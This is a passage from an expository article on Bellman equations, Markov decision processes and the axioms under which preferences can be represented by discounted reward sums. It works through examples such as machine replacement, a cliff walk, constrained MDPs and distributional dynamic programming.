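| Limit | 53.45 | 42.79 | 43.10 | Replace |

The worn machine's value in each round is the larger of its two scores, which is carried into the next round. The better choice stays the same from round 5 onwards, although the values at round 5 are only about half their final size.

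The process converges because each round shrinks the disagreement between any two guesses. Suppose two people begin with different guesses, V and U, that differ by at most 20 in any state. After one round, their scores for a given action contain the same immediate reward, so they can differ only in the discounted average of the next states' values. An average of gaps can't exceed the largest gap, so the scores differ by at most 0.9 × 20 = 18. Picking the best action can't widen the difference, because if no score differs by more than 18, the highest scores can't either. Writing T for one round of updating and ‖V − U‖ for the largest gap in any state, we have

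‖TV − TU‖ ≤ γ‖V − U‖.

A map with this property, for some γ below 1, is a *contraction*. If V and U both solved the equation, updating would leave them unchanged, so the gap between them would be at most γ times itself, and hence zero. The equation therefore has at most one solution. Updating also leaves V* unchanged, so the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) uses the contraction to give a short proof that the solution exists and equals the value of the best policy.

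Convergence is slow when γ is close to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a similar machine problem, with rewards of 1 for a good machine, 0.2 for a worn one and −0.5 for a replacement. Getting every value to within 0.01 takes 6 rounds at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99.

Ronald Howard's *policy iteration*, published in 1960, uses the fact that choices often settle long before values do. It solves the linear equations for one policy, switches to a different action in any state where that action scores higher, and repeats with the new policy. If the owner begins with the policy of never replacing, a good machine is worth 50.9 and a worn one 40. Replacing the worn machine scores −5 + 0.9 × 50.9 = 40.8, so she switches, and the next round yields no further improvement.

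### Local comparisons in place of whole plans

Rawat notes that with 50 states and 50 actions in each, there are 50⁵⁰, or about 10⁸⁵, ways to assign an action to every state. There are even more policies if actions can also depend on the past. Each round of value iteration computes 2,500 scores, one for each action in each state.

The agent also loses nothing by ignoring the past. The bracket in the optimal equation depends only on the present state and the action, so an action that maximises it is best however the agent reached that state. If there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy assigns one action to each state and never changes. Other policies may be equally good, since an agent could choose between tied actions by tossing a coin or alternating. When the choices are continuous, there may be no best action, only a series of ever better ones. Light sets out conditions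 under which a fixed rule still comes as close to optimal as we like.

### Finite, discounted and average-reward goals

Each round in the table also gives the highest expected discounted total for an owner who will close her factory after that many periods. Such an owner should run a worn machine if four or fewer periods remain and replace it if five or more do. With a fixed end date, the best action generally depends on the time left as well as the state of the machine. The recursion needs no discounting here, because a finite sum of finite rewards is always finite.

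Without an end date, the undiscounted total may be infinite for many policies, so it cannot rank them. Bellman (1955), in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a paper on equipment replacement, introduces the discount factor simply to keep the total return finite. In some problems the factor also represents something real, such as impatience, interest rates or the risk of a sudden end, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) list in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. If the factory has a 10 per cent chance of closing after each period, whatever the owner does, her expected undiscounted total is exactly the discounted total with γ = 0.9. This equality no longer holds if running worn machines makes closure more likely.

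A third option is to maximise the average reward per period over the long run. An owner who always replaces worn machines has a good one two-thirds of the time, so she averages (2 × 10 − 5)/3 = 5 per period, against 4 for an owner who never replaces. The corresponding equation is

g + h(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)],

where g is the best average and h(s) measures how much better or worse than average it is to start from s. Here g = 5, h(good) = 10 and h(worn) = 0. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, links this version to the finite one. He proved that, if every state can lead to every other in one step, the best total over N steps grows like N times a constant, and he noted that weaker conditions would do.

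The average-reward version is harder to work with. Adding 100 to both values of h gives another solution, and two guesses that differ by 100 everywhere still differ by 100 after an update. The update is therefore not a contraction and may have several fixed points (*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, 2023). Temporary changes also don't affect the average, so an owner who left her machine idle for the first thousand periods would still average 5.

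Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, approached the undiscounted problem by letting the discount factor γ rise towards 1. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1, and a finite MDP always has one. For the machine, the Blackwell optimal policy is to replace, which is best for every γ above 6/7.

### What the state has to contain

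The Markov assumption is a claim about both the world and the modeller's description of it. In his 1955 paper, Bellman takes a machine's age as the only state variable. This works as long as new machines are no better than old ones were. Once technology improves, the gain from replacing a five-year-old machine depends on the year, so he adds the calendar date to the state. In the 1957 paper, a machine can fail in several ways, and the state records how many items it has made since the last inspection of each source of trouble. With five sources and counts from 0 to 99, there are ten billion states.

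Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which a summary of the past is good enough. Together with the action, the summary must determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next summary. If both conditions hold, solving the Bellman equation over summaries gives a policy as good as any that uses the full history.

Suppose the machine's owner can see neither its wear nor its earnings, though she can replace it at any time for the usual price. If her state records nothing, her only fixed rules are to always run the machine or to always replace it. With γ = 0.9 and a new machine, these rules are worth 50.9 and −50 respectively. But she would get 51.6 by running each machine for six periods and replacing it in the seventh. The state description becomes adequate if it counts the periods since the last replacement. After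 n periods of running, the chance that the machine is still good is 0.5ⁿ, so the count determines the expected reward, and the count and her action determine the next count. She still gets less than the 53.4 available to an owner who can see the wear.

Acting at random can also be worthwhile when the state leaves out information the agent needs. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a room with an exit on the left from one with an exit on the right. If it always turns left, it may be stuck forever, but if it tosses a coin each time, it will eventually get out. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a numerical example with three hidden states and two actions, where some random mixture does better than always taking either action. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) explains that memory may help much more, because a sequence of readings can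 reveal a state that no single reading identifies.

The standard remedy is the agent's *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. The belief state always meets both conditions, but the agent needs the transition probabilities to compute it. Sinha and Mahajan point out that an agent still learning about its environment does not know them.

A state may also predict the future well and still omit something the agent cares about, such as the morning route of the driver who hates going home the way she came. Pitis addresses this by building states from histories. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and the agent ranks all possible continuations the same way after both. For the driver, this splits "leaving the office" into one state for each morning route that changes how she ranks the roads home. The new set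 of states may be infinite even if the environment has finitely many.

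## What must preferences be like for a Bellman equation to hold?

We derived the machine owner's Bellman equation algebraically from a discounted sum of rewards, but we assumed the sum without justifying it. To justify the equation as a description of what she wants, we have to find conditions on her preferences under which such a sum represents them. Several theorems do this by adding conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Most use the original theorem's result that two utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries can differ only in their zero point and unit.

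### What the four axioms give on their own

Given the four axioms, as Bowling and colleagues showed, the reward for a step can always be the change in utility that the step brings. If h is the history so far and h·t is h followed by the next transition t, that reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards along any history add up to that history's utility, because the intermediate terms cancel.

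The driver hates going home the way she came. Suppose a morning trip on either the coast road or the inland road has utility 5, a day using both roads has utility 9, and a day using the same road twice has utility 6. Driving home on the coast road then earns a reward of 4 if she came in by the inland road, but 1 if she came in by the coast road.

These rewards add up correctly, but they only restate the utility function. A modeller still needs a separate number for every history, and with two roads, each extra trip doubles the number of histories. No Bellman equation holds over roads and times of day either, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards.

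Independence does rule out one way the past might matter. Bowling and colleagues note that it implies a condition they call sequential consistency, under which an agent's preferences after a history h do not depend on what might have happened instead of h. The driver meets this condition. If she came in by the coast road, she wants to go home inland, whether she chose the coast road or took it because of a coin toss. But her preferences do depend on the history that did happen, and a Markov reward requires them to depend only on as much of that history as the present state records.

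### Preferences over a state and a plan

Pitis defines the agent's preferences over pairs (s, Π), which he calls *prospects*. In a prospect, the agent starts in state s and follows the policy Π, which may change over time and respond to events along the way. Complete trajectories would be an awkward choice. If the agent risked entering a dangerous place but never did, we would need to know what it would have done there to judge the trajectory. Policies alone are not enough, since one policy may be better than another from some states and worse from others.

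He assumes *Markov preference*, meaning that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the time or on how the agent reached its state. He does not claim that rationality requires this. A designer may impose it on a program without memory, or a modeller may make it true by splitting states until each one includes everything the agent cares about, as with the driver's morning routes.

The agent must also rank lotteries over prospects that begin in different states, although a driver at junction 4 only chooses among plans that begin at junction 4. Pitis imagines the agent making this choice from behind a veil of ignorance, before it knows which state it will start in. He adds that a designer who sets an agent's initial internal state faces a similar choice in practice. He admits that such preferences are hard to observe.

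Four of his seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, *irrelevance of unrealizable actions*, requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from its starting state, even if the policies differ in situations that can never arise.

The sixth is *dynamic consistency*. Let aΠ be the plan of taking action a now and following Π afterwards, and let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states that results from taking a in s. For any other policy Ω, the axiom requires the agent to prefer aΠ to aΩ in state s exactly when it prefers Π to Ω with T(s, a) as the starting point.

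Suppose the driver is about to join the motorway and would rather leave at junction 4 than at junction 5. The axiom requires her to still prefer junction 4 once she has joined but has not yet seen the traffic. She may change her preference after she sees a queue on the slip road.

The seventh axiom, *horizon continuity*, requires that, as n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and then switching to some other policy approaches the utility of following Π forever.

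### The proof of the Bellman relation

If the state s and action a are fixed and only the later policy Π varies, we can score Π just before the action, as U(s, aΠ), or just after it, as E[U(s′, Π)], the average over the states s′ that action a might lead to.

By dynamic consistency, the two scores rank all later policies in the same order. They also agree about lotteries over later policies, because policies can randomise, so tossing a coin between Π and Ω is itself a way to continue. Both scores are expected utilities. They are therefore two von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the same preferences, and one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. If we call the constant R(s, a) and the positive multiplier Γ(s, a), then for every Π

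U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

We could have picked any state and action, so the equation holds for all of them. The proof did not assume that rewards or discount factors exist. The reward is the shift in the zero point between the two scores, and the discount factor is the change in their unit.

Suppose the machine owner has three possible maintenance plans, which will be worth 50, 40 and 20 to her once she has replaced her worn machine. Just before the replacement, the first two are worth 40 and 31. The difference between them is 9 before the replacement and 10 after it, so Γ = 0.9 and R = 40 − 0.9 × 50 = −5. The third plan must then be worth −5 + 0.9 × 20 = 13 before the replacement.

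If she valued it at 15 instead, she would violate dynamic consistency. After the replacement, she is indifferent between the second plan and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first plan and a one-third chance of the third, since both are worth 40. Before the replacement, she would strictly prefer the lottery, since it would be worth 31.7 and the second plan 31.

Because Γ is positive, improving what comes after an action always improves the whole prospect, which is what the principle of optimality needs. The proof doesn't use horizon continuity. Pitis uses that axiom to show that, if any optimal policy exists, one of the optimal policies is a fixed rule from states to actions. (*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, a 2026 paper on agents that choose partly at random, takes his relation as its starting point.)

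### Discount factors that vary or exceed 1

The proof deals with each state and action separately, so the multipliers can differ between them. An MDP with a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but some preferences that satisfy the axioms don't fit any fixed γ, such as those of a walker on a cliff that Pitis describes.

A multiplier can even be greater than 1. In a variant of the same example, the walker tries to stay on a high path, but at each step there is an even chance of sliding down to a lower one, where the rest of the walk is worth 80. Each attempt to stay up earns 25, with Γ = 1.2. The value U of always trying to stay up satisfies

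U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. It is finite because the walker has only a half chance of still being on the high path after each step, and 1.2 × 0.5 is 0.6. A walker who never slipped would collect an unlimited total, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

Economists had earlier derived the same recursion with a multiplier that could not exceed 1. *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1983) did so for an agent with preferences over every possible stream of consumption, where the utilities of those streams are bounded. These assumptions rule out a multiplier of 1.2, because each time we put the same step in front of two streams with unequal utilities, the difference between their utilities would grow by a fifth, eventually exceeding any bound. Pitis objects that the repeated sequence may be impossible, and that it makes no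 sense to ask a chess program to evaluate a game in which it plays the same pawn move forever. His objection works for chess but has less force for consumption, since a household can buy the same groceries every week.

### Forgetting the past and adding up rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach nearly the same equation with a single extra axiom. Their outcomes are finite trajectories through a world whose next state depends only on the present state and action. The axiom, *memorylessness*, states that if a trajectory τ ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens from there, then

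τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

The agent can therefore ignore how it got to a state when it compares ways of going on. By the same argument as before, the utility of a lottery with a transition t in front must be a positive affine transformation of its utility without t. With the empty trajectory at 0, this gives

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ).

Here t comes before the rest of the trajectory, whereas with the history-dependent reward it came at the end. The modeller now needs two numbers for each transition instead of one for each trajectory. Like Γ, the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number.

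A memoryless agent can still behave in ways that no sum of rewards would allow. Suppose a diner values soup at 2 and bread at 1 as starters, and fish at 10 and pie at 9 as main courses, but soup fills her up and halves the value of whatever follows. She prefers soup alone to bread alone, and fish to pie after either starter, so a sum of rewards would have to rank soup and fish above bread and pie. But she prefers bread and pie, which are worth 1 + 9 = 10, to soup and fish, which are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

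To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Suppose two lotteries each have a probability p of starting with the same opening trajectory. Additivity requires that replacing this opening in both lotteries with another that ends in the same state never changes which lottery the agent prefers, even if the lotteries also differ in what happens with the remaining probability 1 − p.

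It takes only a few lines to show that every multiplier must then equal 1. An agent is trivially indifferent between "τ or nothing, with even chances" and "nothing or τ, with even chances". Put t in front of the first item in each. By additivity the agent is still indifferent, now between an even chance of t·τ or nothing and an even chance of t or τ. Hence

r(t) + m(t) u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ),

and m(t) = 1 as long as u(τ) is not zero. Utility is then the plain sum of the rewards. The diner violates additivity because her choice of starter changes how much the main course matters.

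A still stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, fits goals where only the result matters, as in chess but not gymnastics. The utility of a trajectory is then some function of its final state minus the same function of its first state.

### One axiom for every discount from 0 to 1

Bowling and colleagues drop the assumption that the world is Markov. Their agent sees a stream of observations, which need not reveal the state of its environment, and has preferences over lotteries of finite histories. They want an axiom that says how much a transition t shrinks the difference between two futures A and B, without mentioning utility. The idea is that t·A should be better than t·B by γ(t) times as much as A is better than B. As the earlier raffle example showed, comparisons of utility differences can be turned into indifference between mixtures. Here this gives *Temporal γ-Indifference*:

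1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

When γ(t) = 1, all the weights are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone sees a good film or a poor one, and there is a wait before one of them. She must not care which film has the wait, however much better the good one is, because the chance of waiting is one half either way. If she discounts, she does care. Epstein shows that an agent with a multiplier below 1 would rather have the delay attached to the worse of two streams.

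With γ(t) = 0.5, the weights become two-thirds and one-third. Suppose the good film is worth 10, the poor one is worth 4, and waiting halves the value of what follows and then subtracts 1. After a wait, the good film is worth 4 and the poor one 1. The left-hand lottery is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4, and the right-hand one is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4.

To derive rewards from the axiom, let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Writing the indifference as an equation between expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h). We then name u(t) the reward r(t):

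u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the main part of their *Markov Reward Theorem*. Preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if a utility function of this form, with each γ(t) between 0 and 1, represents them. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. The theorem also has a formal version in Lean 4, a language for writing computer-checked proofs.

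The axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1. Bowling and colleagues also allow γ(t) = 0, which makes the agent indifferent to everything after t and lets a designer mark the end of an episode, such as a game. Memorylessness excludes γ(t) = 0 because an agent that prefers one future to another must still prefer it after t.

They also give a procedure for finding the numbers from preferences. It sorts short histories from worst to best and finds a break-even lottery for each. To find a transition's discount γ, it compares going through the transition twice with going through it once. If once is worth 10 and twice is worth 19, the second time adds 9, so γ = 0.9. This comparison can't determine γ if the transition is worth 0, so we would then need to put something else after it.

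### What this settles about the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is too vague to prove or refute because it covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues make it precise by treating a goal as a preference relation on lotteries of finite histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the agent always prefers the lottery of histories that the first policy has produced so far. The discount in the hypothesis's "cumulative sum" may vary with the transition, so the sum covers discounted totals, episodes and average rewards.

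Under this reading, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when goals satisfy the five axioms. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four are enough. The theorem does not establish that all goals satisfy the axioms. A critic of the hypothesis must produce a goal that violates one of them and argue that the goal is reasonable, and a defender must explain why such a goal is not a counterexample.

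Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour they lead to. The distinction is fair, but it defends the hypothesis only for goals that a person could state consistently.

The result also depends on how we connect rewards to preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to an expression in a language, whose meaning is the preference relation it stands for. A reward of 7 means nothing until we say how rewards combine and what we rank by their totals. They regard the "from some time onwards" rule as a natural choice but not the only one. That rule doesn't rank two policies whose totals keep overtaking each other.

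A goal can instead be a set of acceptable policies, as in earlier work that Abel and Ho describe. For some of these sets, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is only to follow one rule that maps states to actions, a reward of +1 for obeying the rule and −1 for breaking it always works.

The preferences can belong to someone other than the learning agent. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who has her own stream of observations and sends the agent a reward based on them. She may see more than the agent does, so a reward that is Markov for her may depend on things the agent can't observe.

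### Koopmans and the constant discount factor

Economists had asked a similar question decades earlier. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over infinite programmes of consumption and showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The best known of the postulates is *stationarity*. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, express it as

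αx ≽ αy if and only if x ≽ y,

where αx means consuming α in the first period and then following programme x one period late. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. By stationarity, he must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Stationarity resembles memorylessness, but Koopmans's programmes involve no chance. Without lotteries, two scores that rank programmes alike can be related by any increasing function, not only an affine one. The value of a programme is then some function of today's utility and the value of the rest, and this function need not add the two.

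Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) use this freedom in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*. They object that discounted sums can favour policies that ruin distant generations even when the economy could sustain everyone. Their alternative has the recursive form, but it counts the present generation's well-being only if the future is better off.

Epstein carries Koopmans's postulates over to lotteries. The value of consuming c and then following programme y becomes v(c) + B(c)U(y), where the multiplier B(c) is less than 1 but may depend on c. To make it constant, he needs a further assumption that preferences over uncertain consumption in the first two periods do not depend on what comes later. Bleichrodt and colleagues use the corresponding condition without lotteries, *initial-tradeoff independence*:

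αβx ≽ γδx if and only if αβy ≽ γδy,

where the Greek letters stand for amounts consumed in the first two periods. They prove that this condition, stationarity and some technical conditions together give a discounted sum with one constant discount factor. (Their proof also repairs Koopmans's version, which had the unintended consequence that utility must be bounded.)

The extra condition excludes preferences like the diner's. If the rest of her evening is worth 1, soup gives her 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and bread gives her 2, so she orders soup. If it is worth 10, soup gives her 7 and bread gives her 11, so she orders bread. With a constant discount factor, the rest of the evening would add the same amount to both options, so it could not affect her choice.

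Pitis compares his dynamic consistency axiom to stationarity, but stationarity concerns preferences that someone holds at one time, while dynamic consistency concerns whether they keep a preference at the next step. On the day before her birthday, a woman might prefer wine to cake for that day but cake to wine for the next. She violates stationarity, because the two choices differ only by a day. But she still prefers cake when her birthday comes, so she does not violate dynamic consistency.

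Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, explain that a person is time consistent if her preferences are both stationary and time invariant, but that the converse does not hold. Preferences are time invariant if the way she ranks options by how far away they are is the same on every date. The philosopher Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In an MDP, the modeller can accommodate the birthday by including the date in the state.

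### Which assumption supports which feature

| Feature of the usual model | Assumption that supplies it | What may take its place otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar | The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, especially completeness and continuity | A set of utility functions, or a list of numbers as in the work of Shakerinava and colleagues |
| Markov reward | Memorylessness, or Markov preference with dynamic consistency | A reward that depends on the whole history |
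| Plain summation | Additivity | A reward plus a multiple of later value |
| Constant discount | Temporal γ-Indifference with the same γ for every transition, or stationarity with initial-tradeoff independence | A multiplier that varies with the state and action |
| Discount no greater than 1 | Bounded utility for every possible stream, or a limit written into the axiom | A multiplier that sometimes exceeds 1, provided the distant future still fades |

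The axioms that philosophers usually defend as requirements of rationality supply only the first row. Dynamic consistency is arguably also a requirement, but it yields a Markov reward only when combined with Markov preference, which depends on what the modeller puts in the state. Rationality does not require the driver's later preferences to be independent of her morning route.

No rationality axiom implies that rewards are simply added up or discounted at a constant rate. The diner has a complete and consistent ranking of meals, and she never changes her mind between courses. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) obtains a fixed discount by adapting Bowling and colleagues' axiom to that special case, which amounts to assuming the fixed discount directly. In a survey of economic models of choice over time, Becker and Boyd attribute the dominance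 of additive utility to its mathematical simplicity and say that researchers set aside whether it was plausible.

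## Which reasonable goals do Bellman models leave out?

Some reasonable goals violate the conditions for a Bellman equation. A modeller can often keep the equation by adding something to the model, though each addition has a drawback.

### Discounts that have to vary

In Pitis's Cliff Example, a woman walks along the side of a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. At each step she can stay on her path or jump down one level, but she can't climb up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50 to her, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that end on the low path.

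| Route | Value |
|---|---|
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump at each step until the low path | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then do the same | 60 |

No MDP with one state per path and a fixed discount factor fits these values. Suppose γ = 0.9. On the high path, adding a step of waiting before a prospect worth 70 gives a prospect worth 60, so the reward for waiting must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. On the middle path, it must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying forever is then worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle path. The walker prefers the high path, but it has the lower value in the model. The same happens for every γ below 1, because the middle path's reward, 70 − 80γ, is always larger than the high path's, 60 − 70γ.

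The walker satisfies all seven of Pitis's axioms, so she breaks only the assumption that the discount is constant. If waiting on the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, waiting once gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever gives 50, as required. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 work. But the model then needs a second number for every state and action, and these numbers are hard to choose well. Pitis notes that raising a discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards over 10 per cent more valuable.

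A model with a fixed discount can get the optimal policy right and still rank other policies wrongly. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy and its value correctly. The model with rewards of −3 and −2 does this, since its optimal policy is for the walker to jump down as soon as she can. But suppose a rockfall blocks the way to the low path. Under the model, staying on the high path is worth −30 and moving permanently to the middle path is worth −20, so the walker should move down. By her own values, staying is worth 50 and moving is worth −2.

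### Unvisited states and patterns of action

David Abel and colleagues published two kinds of counterexample in 2021, and Bowling and colleagues reply to both. In the *steady-state* kind, an agent starts in the left of two states, and action 2 keeps it there. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right. An agent following this policy never reaches the right state, so it has the same history and collects the same reward as an agent that would take action 2 in both states. Therefore, no reward function can rank the acceptable policy higher.

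Bowling and colleagues answer that such a goal breaks their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. This is convincing if a goal concerns what happens. But an employer might want a night guard who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers him one. She could stage an offer now and then, so that an honest guard and a corruptible one would produce different histories. But that would change the environment, and how much the guard's honesty counts would depend on how often she tested it.

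The *entailment* kind concerns patterns across actions. Suppose a clerk must put invoices in one drawer and receipts in the other, and it doesn't matter which goes where. Two policies are acceptable, and switching the drawer for just one type of paper makes either policy unacceptable. If a reward ranked the acceptable policies above the unacceptable ones, no such switch would improve them. In an MDP where both types of paper keep arriving, a policy that no such switch can improve is optimal, so both acceptable policies would be optimal. Either drawer would then be optimal for either type of paper, so putting everything in one drawer would also be optimal, even though it is unacceptable.

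Bowling and colleagues show that this goal violates Temporal γ-Indifference. After filing an invoice in drawer 1, the clerk prefers to put a receipt in drawer 2, and after filing one in drawer 2, she prefers drawer 1. A single ranking of what comes next can't produce both preferences. Recording in the state which drawer she used first fixes this. It only doubles the number of states, but goals that depend on longer patterns need longer records.

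### Penalising variance

A cautious agent may care about how much its total reward varies, as well as the average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two values of the first reward are equally likely, and the agent maximises the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance.

If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − λ/4. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and it scores 1. The second policy is better whenever λ is above 2. The second policy requires the agent to remember the first reward, because it faces the same choice after either one.

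Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to Temporal γ-Indifference too, and say that a richer state overcomes it. Recording the first reward does let the agent follow the best policy. However, the variance penalty also breaks independence, and no record of the past can fix that. With λ = 3, always choosing 1 scores 0.75 and choosing the opposite scores 1. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to decide between these policies has a three-quarters chance of a total of 1 and a one-quarter chance of 2. Its score is 1.25 − 3 × 0.1875 = 0.6875, which is worse than either policy. An expected utility would have to lie between the two. (Whether such preferences are rational is a separate question.)

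### Remembering past reward

Ordinary value iteration stores the expected future total reward for each state, while *distributional* dynamic programming stores the whole probability distribution of that total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* explains that this extra information doesn't by itself enlarge the set of solvable goals. For tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, both methods can maximise only the expected total or an exponential utility of it, so neither can handle every attitude to risk. Exponential utility works because e^(λ(c + x)) = e^(λc) × e^(λx), where c is the reward already collected and x is the future reward. The factor e^(λc) is the same for every option, so the agent can ignore c when choosing.

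The paper adds past reward to the state as a number called the *stock*. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus the total reward so far. With discounting, the agent adds each new reward to the stock and divides the sum by γ, which keeps past and future rewards in the same units.

| Goal | Solvable with stock if the task has a fixed end? | Solvable with stock if it is endless and discounted? |
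|---|---|---|
| Highest average total | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
| Best average over the worst tenth of totals | Yes, with a search over starting stocks | Yes, approximately, with the same search |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest chance of beating a threshold | Yes | The method can fail |

When there is a fixed end and no discounting, adding the stock (the running total of reward) to the state lets the agent maximize the expected value of any utility function of the final total. If f is that function, the reward for each step is f(new stock) − f(old stock). This is Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward, except that the agent needs to remember only one number instead of the whole history. An ordinary Bellman equation over the larger state is usually enough.

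Distributional methods can handle slightly more goals. They require that if one policy does at least as well as another from every starting point, it also does at least as well when the starting point is random. One goal that meets this requirement but isn't an expected utility is to avoid any chance of a negative total, with every nonzero chance counted as equally unacceptable.

The variance penalty fails the test, as the coin toss showed, but a modeller can still handle it indirectly. If x is the total, its mean minus λ times its variance equals the maximum, over all numbers c, of the average of x − λ(x − c)². For each c, this average is an expected utility that the agent can maximise using the stock. The modeller then picks the c that gives the highest maximum. The paper uses a similar search for the average over the worst totals.

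Tasks that can go on forever are harder to handle. Suppose an agent wants the highest chance of a positive total reward, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one more step never lowers that chance as long as the agent takes the reward eventually, so an agent following the method may wait at every step and never collect the reward. The paper rules this out by requiring that small changes in total reward make only proportionately small changes in utility. It leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

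Stock also lets one agent pursue many goals. In the video game Pong, experimenters could get a single trained agent to reach a range of chosen scores by changing its starting stock, but the agent had to learn what to do at every level of stock.

### Limits and strict priorities

A *constrained* MDP maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. For example, a delivery firm might want to maximise profit while averaging no more than one late parcel a day.

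| Plan | Daily profit | Late parcels per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Careful | 4 | 1 |
| Closed | 0 | 0 |

The firm prefers the careful plan to the fast one, because the fast plan breaks the limit. But if we mix each plan half and half with closing, the fast mixture earns 5 with one late parcel, and the careful mixture earns 2. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm prefers the fast mixture, which violates the independence axiom.

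It also violates continuity. The fast mixture is better than careful, and careful is better than fast. But adding any chance of fast to the fast mixture takes it over the limit and makes it worse than careful, so there is no break-even point. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained MDPs can break both axioms.

Replacing the limit with a charge for each late parcel would not make tossing a coin the firm's only best policy. If the charge is below 5, the firm does best by being fast every day, which breaks the limit. If it is above 5, the firm does best by closing. At exactly 5, being fast, closing and every mixture of the two are equally good. Objectives with such limits need methods that allow random policies, and the best policy may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

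Strict priorities, such as refusing any extra risk of disaster, whatever the reward, are easier to accommodate because they violate continuity but not independence. Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and derive a Bellman equation in which each reward is a list and the discount is a matrix. With one infinitely bad outcome, the first entry tracks the chance of avoiding it. The second entry adds up the other rewards, each weighted by that chance. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 10 and then has a 0.8 chance of staying safe, the reward contributes 8.

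They prove that some fixed rule from states to actions is still best from every starting state, as long as each entry's own multiplier is below 1. In their model of disaster, the multiplier for safety is 1, so the theorem doesn't directly cover endless tasks of this kind. If the task has a fixed end, the agent can still plan backward, comparing lists instead of single numbers.

An agent that puts safety strictly first can never accept a slightly higher risk of disaster, however much it would gain in other ways. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such goals may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough if the environment is known. For instance, suppose any two available policies either carry the same risk of disaster or differ in risk by at least one in a million, and their other rewards never differ by more than 100. Then a penalty above 100 million for disaster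 leads to the same choices as putting safety strictly first.

### People who discount differently

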